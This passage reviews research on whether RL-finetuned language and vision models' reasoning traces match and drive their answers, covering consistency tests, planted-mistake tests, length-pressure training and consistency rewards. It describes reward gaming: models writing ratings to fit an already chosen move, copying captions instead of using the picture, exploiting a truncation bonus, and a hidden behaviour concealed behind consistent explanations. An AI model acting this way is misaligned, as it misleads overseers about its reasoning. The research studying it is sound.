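In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured a model throughout training, not only at the start and end. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, on about 47,000 questions about counting and where objects are. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the right format alone earned 0.1. At successive checkpoints, an LLM judge decided whether the final judgement in each reasoning trace matched the answer. The researchers call this faithfulness, but explain that they mean agreement between reasoning and answer.

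On ordinary questions from five test sets, accuracy rose during training while the judge's score, the share of responses whose trace is both correct and consistent with the answer, generally fell. The paper shows this only as curves. The widening gap between them means that more responses had a correct answer without a correct, matching trace. If, hypothetically, accuracy rose from 70 to 80 per cent while the score fell from 65 to 60 per cent, the share of such responses would grow from 5 to 20 per cent. The score has to be read alongside accuracy because a fall in the score alone could just mean more wrong answers. The curves don't show what happened to the traces that led to wrong answers.

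Adding 2,100 geometry problems to the training data improved accuracy but did not stop the drift. Training on misleading captions did not stop it either. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the drift, since three judge models all agreed on 89 to 94 per cent of responses in a related test. Chance is a bigger concern, because Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed sometimes affected results more than the choice of training data. The general direction is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the training recipes.

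Models may hardly need a trace to answer these questions. Zhao and colleagues also tested five published models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They ended each model's trace after a stock sentence and made it answer. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by five or six points in the other two. The models that best resisted a misleading start to their reasoning were also the least consistent, even on ordinary questions.

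Four closed models, two each from OpenAI and Google, were much more consistent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in current open training recipes, not the task. Another possible reason is that these closed models reason privately before they reply. Once a model has worked out its answer, it can easily write a trace for the reader that matches.

### A planted mistake

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) combined a test of consistency with a test of dependence. They first let a model answer a question normally, producing an output $o$ with reasoning $r$ and answer $a$. Then they started the model's trace with a flawed argument for a different answer and let the model continue, producing a second output $o'$ with new reasoning $r_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a'$. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, decided which answer each part supported, written $S(\cdot)$.

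An output has *stance consistency*, written $\chi = 1$, if every part supports the same answer or a later part explicitly identifies what was wrong with an earlier one. The planted argument has *causal influence* if it changes where the reasoning or the answer ends up:

$$\kappa = \mathbf{1}\left[S(r_{\text{new}}) \neq S(r) \ \text{or} \ S(a') \neq S(a)\right]$$

A model passes a question only if $\chi(o) = 1$, $\chi(o') = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$. A question counts only if the planted argument supports a different answer from the model's original reasoning. Coverage is the share of questions that count.

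In the earlier shopping sum, the model originally reached 22. The experimenters start its trace with "4 × 3 = 14, so the total is 24".

| What the model does next | $\chi(o')$ | $\kappa$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 24 and answers 24 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| Accepts 24, then answers 22 without explanation | 0 | 1 | fail |
| Works towards 22 without mentioning the mistake, and answers 22 | 0 | 0 | fail |
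| Points out that 4 × 3 = 12 and answers 22 | 1 | 0 | fail |

Under this formula, a model fails if it openly catches the mistake and returns to its original answer, even though that is the best of the four responses. Training a model to check its work could therefore lower its score. However, Han and colleagues report that most failures are breaks in stance consistency after the planted argument, as in the second and third rows, and that missing causal influence is a secondary cause.

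The test used published versions of two 7-billion-parameter models and 7,186 questions on mathematics, code, law and other subjects. The table gives the pass rate, with coverage in brackets.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% (0.69) | 65.9% (0.42) |
| SFT | 60.1% (0.74) | 61.4% (0.70) |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | 58.7% (0.54) | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% (0.72) | 50.9% (0.73) |

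Reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the pass rate by 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo, with coverage almost unchanged. Without SFT, it made hardly any difference to MiMo. Han and colleagues suggest that SFT rewards a coherent trace, while reinforcement learning rewards only format and correctness. That could explain the falls, but by the same reasoning the pass rate should also have fallen in the version that skipped SFT.

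The pass rates for the two MiMo versions trained by reinforcement learning are based on different questions, so the gap between them might partly reflect their mix of tasks. Reweighting the task scores of the SFT-plus-reinforcement-learning version to match the other version's mix raises its overall pass rate from 46.3 to about 48.8 per cent, which removes only a fifth of the gap. Much of the rest comes from mathematics, where its pass rate was 7 per cent against the other version's 34, and from questions about medical abstracts, where it was 42 per cent against 70.

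These falls are not directly comparable with the chess results. Han and colleagues found that inconsistency in ordinary outputs was comparatively rare. Their evidence mostly shows how a model handles an argument that someone else put into its trace, which it may treat differently from its own reasoning.

SFT alone had little effect on MiMo and lowered Olmo's score by about four points, though Olmo's coverage also changed a lot. The results of an early study by Lobo and colleagues were less reassuring about SFT, since Llama usually became less sensitive to having its trace cut short. But they fine-tuned on answers without traces, which does not train a model to use a trace, while SFT for reasoning models normally includes traces.

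### Do reasoning models depend more on their steps?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They call a model rigid if changes to its reasoning leave its answer the same. They had 16 models write out numbered steps, then removed one step at a time and asked for the answer again. *Necessity* is the share of removals that change the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of steps that lead to the original answer when shown alone. The overall score is

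$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

so it is high when most steps matter and none is enough alone. The table covers seven of the models on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive or negative and solving GSM8K problems.

| Model | How the paper classes it | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
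| o4-mini | trained by RL to reason | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | trained by RL to reason | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | trained by RL to reason | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | reasons without such training | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general-purpose | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | general-purpose | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
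| gpt-oss-120b | general-purpose | 0.3% | 98.9% | 10.9% | 88.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning is the strongest predictor of whether a model uses its reasoning steps. But they compare models that differ in size, data and architecture as well as in training, and they don't test any model before and after reinforcement learning.

The classes are also doubtful. DeepSeek released R1 at 32 and 70 billion parameters only as distilled models, made by training Qwen and Llama models by SFT on the full R1's outputs. These models imitate one trained by reinforcement learning but had no reinforcement-learning stage themselves. OpenAI says it post-trained gpt-oss-120b in much the same way as o4-mini, with a large reinforcement-learning stage, yet the paper classes gpt-oss-120b as general-purpose. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they classed Grok-4 by its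 behaviour, so Grok-4 cannot be used as evidence about what causes that behaviour.

The results for o4-mini on film reviews are hard to believe. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that guessed after seeing a single step would match its original verdict about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6 per cent of the time. Reordering the steps changed its answer in 91 per cent of cases. If these figures reflect real verdicts, the model reversed itself almost every time. More likely, it often returned no answer that the program could read, and the program counted each missing answer as a change. If so, this is the same problem as the missing win rates, except that here it makes the model look better.

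The two tests broadly agree on the three models that also appear in Han and colleagues' main results. In Han and colleagues' test, the distilled 32B model passed on 64 per cent of questions, the distilled 70B model on 56 per cent and gpt-oss-120b on 28 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty's test also puts both distilled models well above gpt-oss-120b, on film reviews and on GSM8K. With the training histories corrected, both sets of results show the SFT models depending on their traces more than the model trained by reinforcement learning. Three models from different families can't establish a general rule, but their results remove most of the apparent contradiction.

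### Correct reasoning that the model doesn't follow

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) provides a clearer exception. It tested Google's Gemma 2 models on tasks including a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average payoffs. Always pressing the button that has done best so far is risky, because the player may not have tried a better one enough times to recognize it.

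A standard rule, the upper confidence bound, deals with this by adding a bonus to each button's average payoff. In its usual form, the score of button $i$ after $t$ presses in total is

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the button's average payoff and $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pressed it. Suppose button A has paid 0.6 on average over 20 presses and button B 0.5 over two. Their scores are about 1.16 and 2.26, so the rule chooses B.

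Schmied and colleagues asked the model to calculate such scores in its trace and act on them. The model correctly identified the button with the highest score in nearly nine in ten traces, but it often pressed the one with the best payoff so far instead. In the example, it would work out that B was better and then press A. They call this the knowing-doing gap, which in the terms used here is low consistency combined with mostly correct reasoning. The test is almost the same as the one for logic consistency in chess, with buttons in place of moves and scores in place of win rates.

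They then trained models with reinforcement learning on the models' own traces, using rewards from the game. The models explored more, and the gap between their reasoning and their actions narrowed, whereas in chess, rewarding actions had widened it.

The quality of the traces may explain the difference. In the bandit task, the trace usually recommended a better action than the model would have chosen by habit, so a model that followed its trace would get more reward. The chess traces after SFT contained win rates that were wrong by more than 30 points on average, and following them led to the best move only about a fifth of the time, so a chess model could get more reward by finding moves in some other way. If so, outcome rewards strengthen whichever source of answers is more accurate, and consistency rises if that source is the trace and falls otherwise.

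The puzzle tasks gave similar results. Expert traces that helped the model find answers also made it depend more on its reasoning. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a chess model on the same template, one with accurate win rates and one with inaccurate ones, and then give both the same reward for moves.

Writing a reasoning trace can narrow a similar gap without further training. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They used the model's internal activations to estimate what it had registered about its position, and its moves to infer which squares it preferred. They then used these estimates to calculate how much value each move lost compared with the best move. The average loss was 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning first and 0.268 when it reasoned first.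 In three failures, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

### Training for shorter reasoning

Companies also train models to reason in fewer words, because long traces are expensive. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the traces less informative. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and using one of three methods to limit length. One method cuts off any response above a fixed limit, another (L1) gives the model a target length in the prompt, and the third (GLP) rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem.

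Their measure of faithfulness is how well a trace helps other models predict what the model will do on a related question. The predictors might see a patient's record and the model's diagnosis, then have to guess its diagnosis of a similar patient. They guess once without the trace and once with it. If their accuracies are $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

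A rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent closes a third of the gap to 100 per cent, so the score is 33 per cent. Before training, the three models scored between 30 and 38 per cent.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70 per cent, and its score dropped from 38 to about 21. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65 per cent, but its score rose from 30 to 33, so shorter traces alone did not cause the decline. Across the 15 settings, the change in score correlated at 0.46 with the change in trace length and at 0.87 with the change in agreement among ten resampled answers to the same question.

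That agreement is the other sense of "consistency", and it limits how accurately any trace can predict the model's answers. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60 per cent of the time, nobody can correctly predict its answers to that question more than 60 per cent of the time.

The largest losses were on a diabetes dataset. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1 per cent of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of L1 training, it predicted diabetes in 91 per cent of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Agreement among resampled answers fell from 99.4 to 83.5 per cent, and the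 score fell from 76.7 to 11.8.

This makes traces less useful for predicting what a model will do next, but it does not necessarily mean that the traces fail to match the answers. Each trace could still lead to its own answer while the model reached different conclusions from one sample to the next. The traces themselves did get somewhat worse on related questions where the model's answer changed, misleading the predictors by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

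The short traces still worked well for the narrower purpose of detecting what had influenced an answer. A monitor that read only the trace could usually detect when a user's known views had influenced the answer. When the influence was a misleading remark in a medical question, detection became much worse only under the tightest length limit.

### Different measures or different models?

Both explanations are right, for different studies.

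| Study | Comparison | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GSM8K | same model before and after RL | answer against the trace's conclusion | 82 → 62% and 85 → 73% |
| Zhao and colleagues | same model during RL | the same, counting only correct traces | fell as accuracy rose |
| Han and colleagues | successive versions of two models | response to a planted mistake | 60 → 46% and 61 → 51% after SFT; 59 → 59% without it |
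| Lobo and colleagues | same model before and after SFT on answers | effect of cutting the trace short | usually smaller in Llama, little change in GPT-4 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | 16 different models | effect of removing one step | highest in o4-mini and the distilled R1 models |
| Schmied and colleagues | same kind of model before and after RL | action against the trace's own scores | gap narrowed |
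| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | same model before and after RL with length pressure | how well the trace predicts related answers | fell in 11 of 15 settings |

Basu and Chakraborty's result conflicts with the others because it comes from comparing different models. Differences between o4-mini and GPT-5.4 can have many causes, and a model that depends heavily on its reasoning steps may have depended on them even more before its last stage of training.

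The choice of measure explains most of the remaining disagreement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which outcome-based reinforcement learning improved faithfulness at first but then plateaued. Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions and checked whether the model disclosed using them in its reasoning. A model can disclose hints more often while the conclusions in its reasoning match its answers less often, so that finding is compatible with the declines in chess and arithmetic.

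The bandit result is different because it uses the same comparison as the chess test, between what the trace recommends and what the model does, and consistency still rose. Outcome-only reinforcement learning therefore does not always lower consistency. The declines measured this way, in chess, arithmetic and questions about pictures, all come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Closed models were more consistent in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but outside researchers can't tell whether training made them so without access to earlier versions.

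## Does rewarding consistency improve the reasoning or only the score?

The obvious remedy for traces that don't match their answers is to reward the traces as well. Kim and colleagues did this for chess, and their Qwen3-8B model then played the move its trace rated highest in 97.8 per cent of positions, with no loss of accuracy. But the reward included a bonus for this agreement, and a model can earn that bonus by picking a move first and then rating it highest. We therefore need measures that were not part of the reward to tell whether the reasoning improved.

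### Verifiable process supervision

Kim and colleagues call their method verifiable process supervision (VPS). Training starts from the same SFT model as the outcome-only runs, but a program now checks the claims in each trace and adds the result to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k r_k$$

$R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the format and $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the move. Each $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1, so a flawless trace earns as much reward as a guaranteed win.

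| Claim | How the program scores it |
|---|---|
| Win rate | 1 within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's, falling to 0 at 10 points |
| Pawn score | 1 within 0.1 pawns, falling to 0 at 3 pawns; 0 if the trace favours the wrong side |
| Continuation | matching the engine's earlier moves counts for more than matching later ones |
| Capture | 1 for the right piece and square, otherwise 0 |
| Check | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
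| Forced checkmate | partial credit for nearly the right number of moves |
| Logic consistency | 1 if the chosen move has the highest win rate in the trace |

In the position scored by hand earlier, the win rates were off by 8, 3 and 2 points, which would score 0.20, 0.71 and 0.81. A missing claim scores 0, so leaving out the win rates now lowers the score.

The weights change during training to favour the claims the model still gets wrong. For each claim, the program keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of recent scores and sets

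$$w_k \propto \exp\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{T}\right)$$

with $T = 1$ and a minimum weight of 0.05. If there were only three claims, with averages of 0.98 for checks, 0.30 for pawn scores and 0.05 for continuations, their weights would be 0.18, 0.36 and 0.46.

The model learned to identify checks almost perfectly within 50 steps, and the weight for checks fell from one seventh to the minimum. The weight for continuations grew to 0.24, the largest of the seven, yet the model's score for them on the training positions stayed below 0.05, so the extra weight evidently didn't teach the model to get them right. The adaptive weights helped more when SFT had used a million positions instead of 10,000. With a million, the win-rate error was 18.7 points for adaptive weights and 22.0 for fixed weights.

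Logic consistency was already 96 per cent after SFT, so under the same rule it should have had one of the lowest weights. The bonus probably served mainly to stop consistency from falling. The other rewards also encourage consistency, because a model that states accurate win rates and plays the best move is automatically consistent.

### What improved without a reward?

The table compares VPS with outcome-only training from the same starting point.

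| Measure | Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | Qwen3-8B, VPS | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| Elo rating | 1670 | 1706 | 1670 | 1744 |
| Logic consistency | 0.721 | 0.978 | 0.312 | 0.985 |
| Win-rate error | 0.452 | 0.218 | 0.732 | 0.286 |
| Principal-variation overlap | 0.183 | 0.376 | 0.330 | 0.362 |
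| Capture accuracy | 0.215 | 0.615 | 0.120 | 0.523 |
| Check accuracy | 0.936 | 0.988 | 0.441 | 0.996 |
| Candidate coverage | 0.302 | 0.441 | 0.385 | 0.508 |
| Distinct candidates | 1.65 | 3.10 | 2.39 | 4.94 |

The two smaller Qwen3 models, whose consistency had fallen to almost zero, reached 97 and 98 per cent with VPS. Their estimates were still poor, though. Qwen3-8B's estimated win rates were off by 22 points on average, compared with 31 after SFT, so its answers almost always matched estimates that were often badly wrong.

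Candidate coverage and the number of distinct candidates are the most informative rows, because neither was rewarded directly. A model could earn the full consistency bonus by naming a single move, but both models named more moves than before, and coverage more than doubled compared with SFT. High coverage is easier to achieve with nearly five candidates per trace, as R1-Distill-Llama-8B had, and the reward may also indirectly favour the engine's top moves if those are the only ones the program can check.

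The results were less favourable to VPS when the prompt changed. The VPS model stayed ahead with every prompt, but it was no more robust than the model trained only on outcomes. When Kim and colleagues removed the reminders about chess, accuracy fell by 2.0 points after VPS and 1.4 after outcome-only training. When they allowed completely free-form reasoning, it fell by 4.8 and 4.1 points. The paper describes the losses as consistently smaller for VPS, but by its own figures they are slightly larger.

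### Changing the numbers in the trace

Kim and colleagues also altered traces after the model had written them. Changing the order of the candidates' win rates changed the final move in 93.6 per cent of positions after VPS and 41.5 per cent after outcome-only training. Replacing the move named in the trace's conclusion with another candidate changed the final move in 83.6 per cent of positions after VPS and 57.8 per cent after outcome-only training.

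This is stronger evidence than the consistency score. A model can be consistent because it rates the moves and then plays the best one, or because it chooses a move first and then writes ratings to match. Both get the same bonus and the same score. Altering the ratings distinguishes the two, because a model that had already chosen its move would be unlikely to change it. Training never rewarded the model for how it responded to an altered trace, so this test measures more than what was rewarded.

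The gap between the two models is harder to interpret. Many of the outcome-only model's traces contained no clear ranking to reorder. The paper also reports no result for the SFT model, which played its highest-rated move 96 per cent of the time and might have followed altered numbers just as often, so VPS may have preserved a behaviour learned in SFT instead of creating it. The test also counts any change of move, although a switch to the move the altered numbers now favour would be more informative.

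The result also doesn't show how the model arrived at its win rates. If working out better win rates led it to better moves, it should have played clearly better than a model that mostly ignored its own win rates. It found the best move only 0.2 points more often in the main results, and 2.4 points more often in the prompt test, which averaged three seeds. Perhaps the win rates largely record a preference the model already has when it starts writing them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which uses consistency as a training constraint for models that control robots, acknowledges that the constraint "filters out unfaithful traces but does not certify the underlying computation".

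### One reward at a time

Kim and colleagues rewarded the two properties of the trace separately on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, apparently in addition to the usual reward for the answer. The SFT model is included for comparison.

| Training | Accuracy | Step arithmetic | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Outcome-only | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Reward for step arithmetic | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
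| Reward for consistency | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Both rewards | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Rewarding either consistency or step arithmetic improved both. Compared with outcome-only training, the consistency reward raised step arithmetic by 20.5 points, about four fifths of the gain from rewarding arithmetic directly. The arithmetic reward likewise raised consistency about four fifths as much as the consistency reward did. The researchers conclude that each reward mainly improves the property it targets, but each was only somewhat better than the other reward at improving that property.

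Those two side effects need different explanations. The arithmetic reward only restored consistency to its SFT level, which could have happened simply because the model kept writing in a format the program could read. Format can't explain why the consistency reward raised step arithmetic 22 points above its SFT level. A more likely reason is that the model had to give the right answer and match it to the trace's conclusion, so the conclusion had to be right too. Correct sums are the easiest way to reach a right conclusion.

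There is much less of this pressure in chess. A trace can get both the move reward and the consistency reward by giving the best move the highest number, even if all its numbers are far from the engine's. Rewarding consistency alone should therefore improve the reasoning more in arithmetic than in chess, where the separate rewards for accurate claims matter more. Nobody seems to have run the chess version of this experiment.

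### When a judge supplies the reward

Most reasoning contains no claims that a program can check, so researchers often use a language model to supply the reward. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score each chess trace during training for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other judges then graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Qwen3-8B trained with | GPT-4o's score | Gemini 3 Flash's score |
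|---|---|---|
| Reward for the move only, no SFT | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Reward from GPT-4o-mini | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| VPS | 3.42 | 3.50 |

The paper compares the judge-trained model only with VPS, but comparing it with the outcome-only model is more revealing. Although the judge-trained model was trained to score well with one judge, two other judges rated its traces about the same as or lower than those of the outcome-only model, which got no reward for its reasoning. According to the paper, the judge-trained model often wrote as if thinking out loud, and GPT-4o-mini may have wrongly scored this self-questioning style as careful reasoning.

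The weight of the reward also matters. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical question-answering model with increasing weight on a faithfulness reward. Its faithfulness measure, EC-F1, rose with the weight, from 58.7 without the reward to 86.2 at the highest weight. Accuracy and a second quality score peaked at half that weight, then declined as the model began to hedge. The accuracy differences are only about one point and could be chance, but choosing the weight by EC-F1 alone would have meant picking the highest one.

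*GRACE* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It defines a reasoning trace as faithful when a supplied text supports its steps. Rewarding only the answer lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6 according to a Qwen judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to a Gemma judge. Adding a reward from a separate Qwen3 model trained to score individual steps raised faithfulness according to both judges and also improved the answers. The Gemma judge's result is stronger evidence because Gemma and the reward model come from different model families.

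### A shortcut through the captions

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the drift they had found in models that answer questions about pictures. They gave credit only if the answer was correct and the trace supported it, which restored consistency.

Problems appeared when the researchers combined this reward with training data meant to make the model harder to mislead. In that data, 40 per cent of the questions came with extra text, split equally between correct captions, wrong captions, correct openings to the reasoning trace and wrong openings. They hoped the model would learn to check the text against the picture.

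The model instead learned only to follow the helpful text. If a caption correctly states that the cat is to the left of the boat, the model can repeat this in its trace, answer "left" and get the full reward for a consistent trace and answer without using the picture. Following a wrong caption earns nothing, but learning to tell correct captions from wrong ones is much harder than copying. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a reward can't produce both consistency and robustness unless the model can already distinguish good context from bad.

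### Rewarding dependence directly

If consistency is too easy to fake, one could reward the model for depending on its trace. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did this with Qwen3-8B. The model follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13 per cent of the time. The reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

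where dep is 1 if the model decides differently after its full reasoning than after a version cut off partway. A correct decision that depends on the rest of the trace therefore earns 30 per cent more.

The bonus did not make the model depend more on what it wrote, and a control shows why. Cutting the original model's reasoning in half changed 27.7 per cent of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Without any reasoning, this model speaks at almost every opportunity, and any disturbance to the reasoning pushes it towards speaking. The truncation test mostly measured whether the reasoning was intact, so a model could earn the bonus by reacting to the interruption, whatever the missing half contained.

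Mendi and Bent see this as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. They use the difference between the two rates, 12.6 points here, to estimate how much the content of the first half makes the model return to its original decision. They then trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
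|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decision and dependence | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

All six results are statistically significant when each run is tested on its own, including the negative one, so a single run can be misleading. The averages differ by 5.6 points, which is only about one standard error, while the accuracy-only runs differ among themselves by up to 18 points. Every trained model also scored below the original.

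The training may also have been too weak to test the idea properly. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the outputs received the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. A run with more varied outputs reduced the share of such groups to about 3 in 16 without improving the quality of the decisions, but Mendi and Bent do not report how it affected dependence. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this particular reward than against rewarding dependence in general. Yu and colleagues had more success on puzzles, where rewarding either dependence or sufficiency generally raised the other.

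### Do gains carry over to other measures?

An early attempt to train for faithfulness used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions, then fine-tuned them on the traces with the best truncation scores. On the LogiQA logic questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 0.40 to 0.51, but fine-tuning on unselected traces already gave 0.49, so selection added only 0.02. On algebra problems the score did not improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored as more faithful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but its accuracy dropped by about 20 per cent. Ley and colleagues concluded that the gains were marginal and did not generalise.

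Sun and colleagues studied the question more systematically. Training on one of the four trace-editing tests raised scores on the others in only about two thirds of cases. The study also used a test that edits the model instead of its trace, making it "unlearn" the knowledge behind a reasoning step, and checks whether the answer changes. Training on a trace-editing test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning test was more reliable, improving scores on the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Those measures were the four trace-editing tests and a fifth that compares how much each word of the question influenced the trace and the answer.

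These counts show only the direction of each change, and the changes were small. Scores on most of these tests can range from −1 to 1, and the average gain was 0.013 from SFT on the best traces and 0.020 from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the best trace over the worst. The cases also share models and questions, so they are not independent.

Sun and colleagues got much larger gains by merging two trained models, which means adding together their parameter changes. Merging a Llama model trained on truncation with one trained on filler raised both scores to about 0.38, from 0.12 and 0.15. The paraphrase score, which should ideally be zero, moved from −0.022 to −0.040. Part of the gains may have come from the merged model becoming more sensitive to any change in its trace, which would raise the truncation and filler scores even if the model used its reasoning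 no better.

### Checks for a trained-in score

After a model has been rewarded for consistency, the most useful check is a test, not used in the reward, of whether its answers depend on its reasoning. For chess, that means repeating the win-rate test on traces that give at least two different win rates, and counting only switches to the move that the altered numbers favour. The same test should be run on the SFT and outcome-only models. Regenerating the answer from unaltered traces would show how often the move changes anyway, and a filler control would guard against the mistake in *Why2Speak*.

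Researchers also need to check the claims with a measure that was not part of the reward. After VPS, win-rate error on tactical puzzles is no longer such a measure, but they could use quiet positions from ordinary games, or claims that the reward did not cover. If a judge supplied the reward, a judge from another model family should do the grading, and people should check that judge again after training. The main judge used by Zhao and colleagues agreed with the majority of human annotators on 91.8 per cent of 600 examples, but those examples came from published models that other teams had trained. A model trained against a judge may learn to write the kind of trace that the judge grades incorrectly.

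Planting hints in test questions can reveal when a model takes a shortcut, even if its stated reasoning matches its answer. The training data should contain no such hints, as in the mathematics experiment by Jia and colleagues, because the model may otherwise learn to give the expected response.

Researchers also need to repeat the training, and three runs may be far too few. If runs vary as much as they did in *Why2Speak*, researchers would need roughly 20 runs per reward for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 5.6 points. Finally, they should not use any of these checks to choose a checkpoint or the weight of a reward, because the check would then become a target too.

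## Why does agreement fall short of showing genuine reasoning?

Even if a model's traces match its answers 98 per cent of the time, and no reward or scoring rule has inflated the figure, agreement alone doesn't establish that the model reached its answers by the reasoning it wrote down. The steps must also be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the trace must include whatever settled the answer.

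How much agreement adds depends on how often a trace would agree with its answer anyway. Write $F$ for a faithful trace, $U$ for an unfaithful one and $C$ for consistency. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(U \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(C \mid U)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(U)}$$

Agreement can be weak evidence that a trace is faithful, because a model that has settled on an answer can easily write a trace that leads to it. Suppose that half of a model's traces are faithful, and that 99 per cent of the faithful traces and 95 per cent of the unfaithful ones agree with their answers. With these invented numbers, agreement raises the probability that a trace is faithful only from 50 to 51 per cent, while disagreement lowers it to 17 per cent. Disagreement is therefore the stronger evidence, provided that faithful traces seldom disagree with their answers.

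### Keeping the story straight

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that output-level tests only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. One computation could produce the answer and another the explanation, and the two might not share parameters. In an extreme case, a model trained to have a hidden behaviour could conceal it behind perfectly consistent explanations. The same parameters can also produce contradictory outputs, so failing such a test doesn't reveal the internal process either.

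Researchers ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 7B's faithfulness score ranged from 1 to 65 per cent, depending on the test. GPT-2's answers stayed the same after nearly all edits to its input, so it scored 100 per cent on the paraphrase test, which counts an unchanged answer as faithful, and 0 per cent on the planted-mistake test, which counts an unchanged answer as unfaithful.

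This disagreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Llama 2 7B answered 32 per cent of those questions correctly with a trace, close to the 33 per cent or so expected from guessing, so there may have been little reasoning for the trace to reflect. The tests also detect different faults, and a model can have one without another.

The argument applies more strongly to consistency scores than to tests that edit the reasoning trace, because those tests can at least show that the answer depends on the trace.

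Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and, separately, to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. For example, if a shopping question included a note giving the total, and the note determined the answer while the prices determined the explanation, the score would be low. Scores run from −1 to 1, and no model scored above 0.18 on the sentence task. Parcalabescu and Frank consider CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency too, though one that comes closer to the model's internals.

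### Must a faithful trace be consistent?

The July 2026 study *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* accepts that passing a consistency check proves little, but argues that a faithful model must pass. If so, failing the check rules out faithfulness.

The study's driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then outputs a path for the car. Under the study's definition, the model is faithful only if each stage depends on the stage before it and on nothing else. A judge checks five pairs of stages $(u, v)$ and sets $R(u,v)$ to 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. The trace $\tau$ passes only if all five pairs do:

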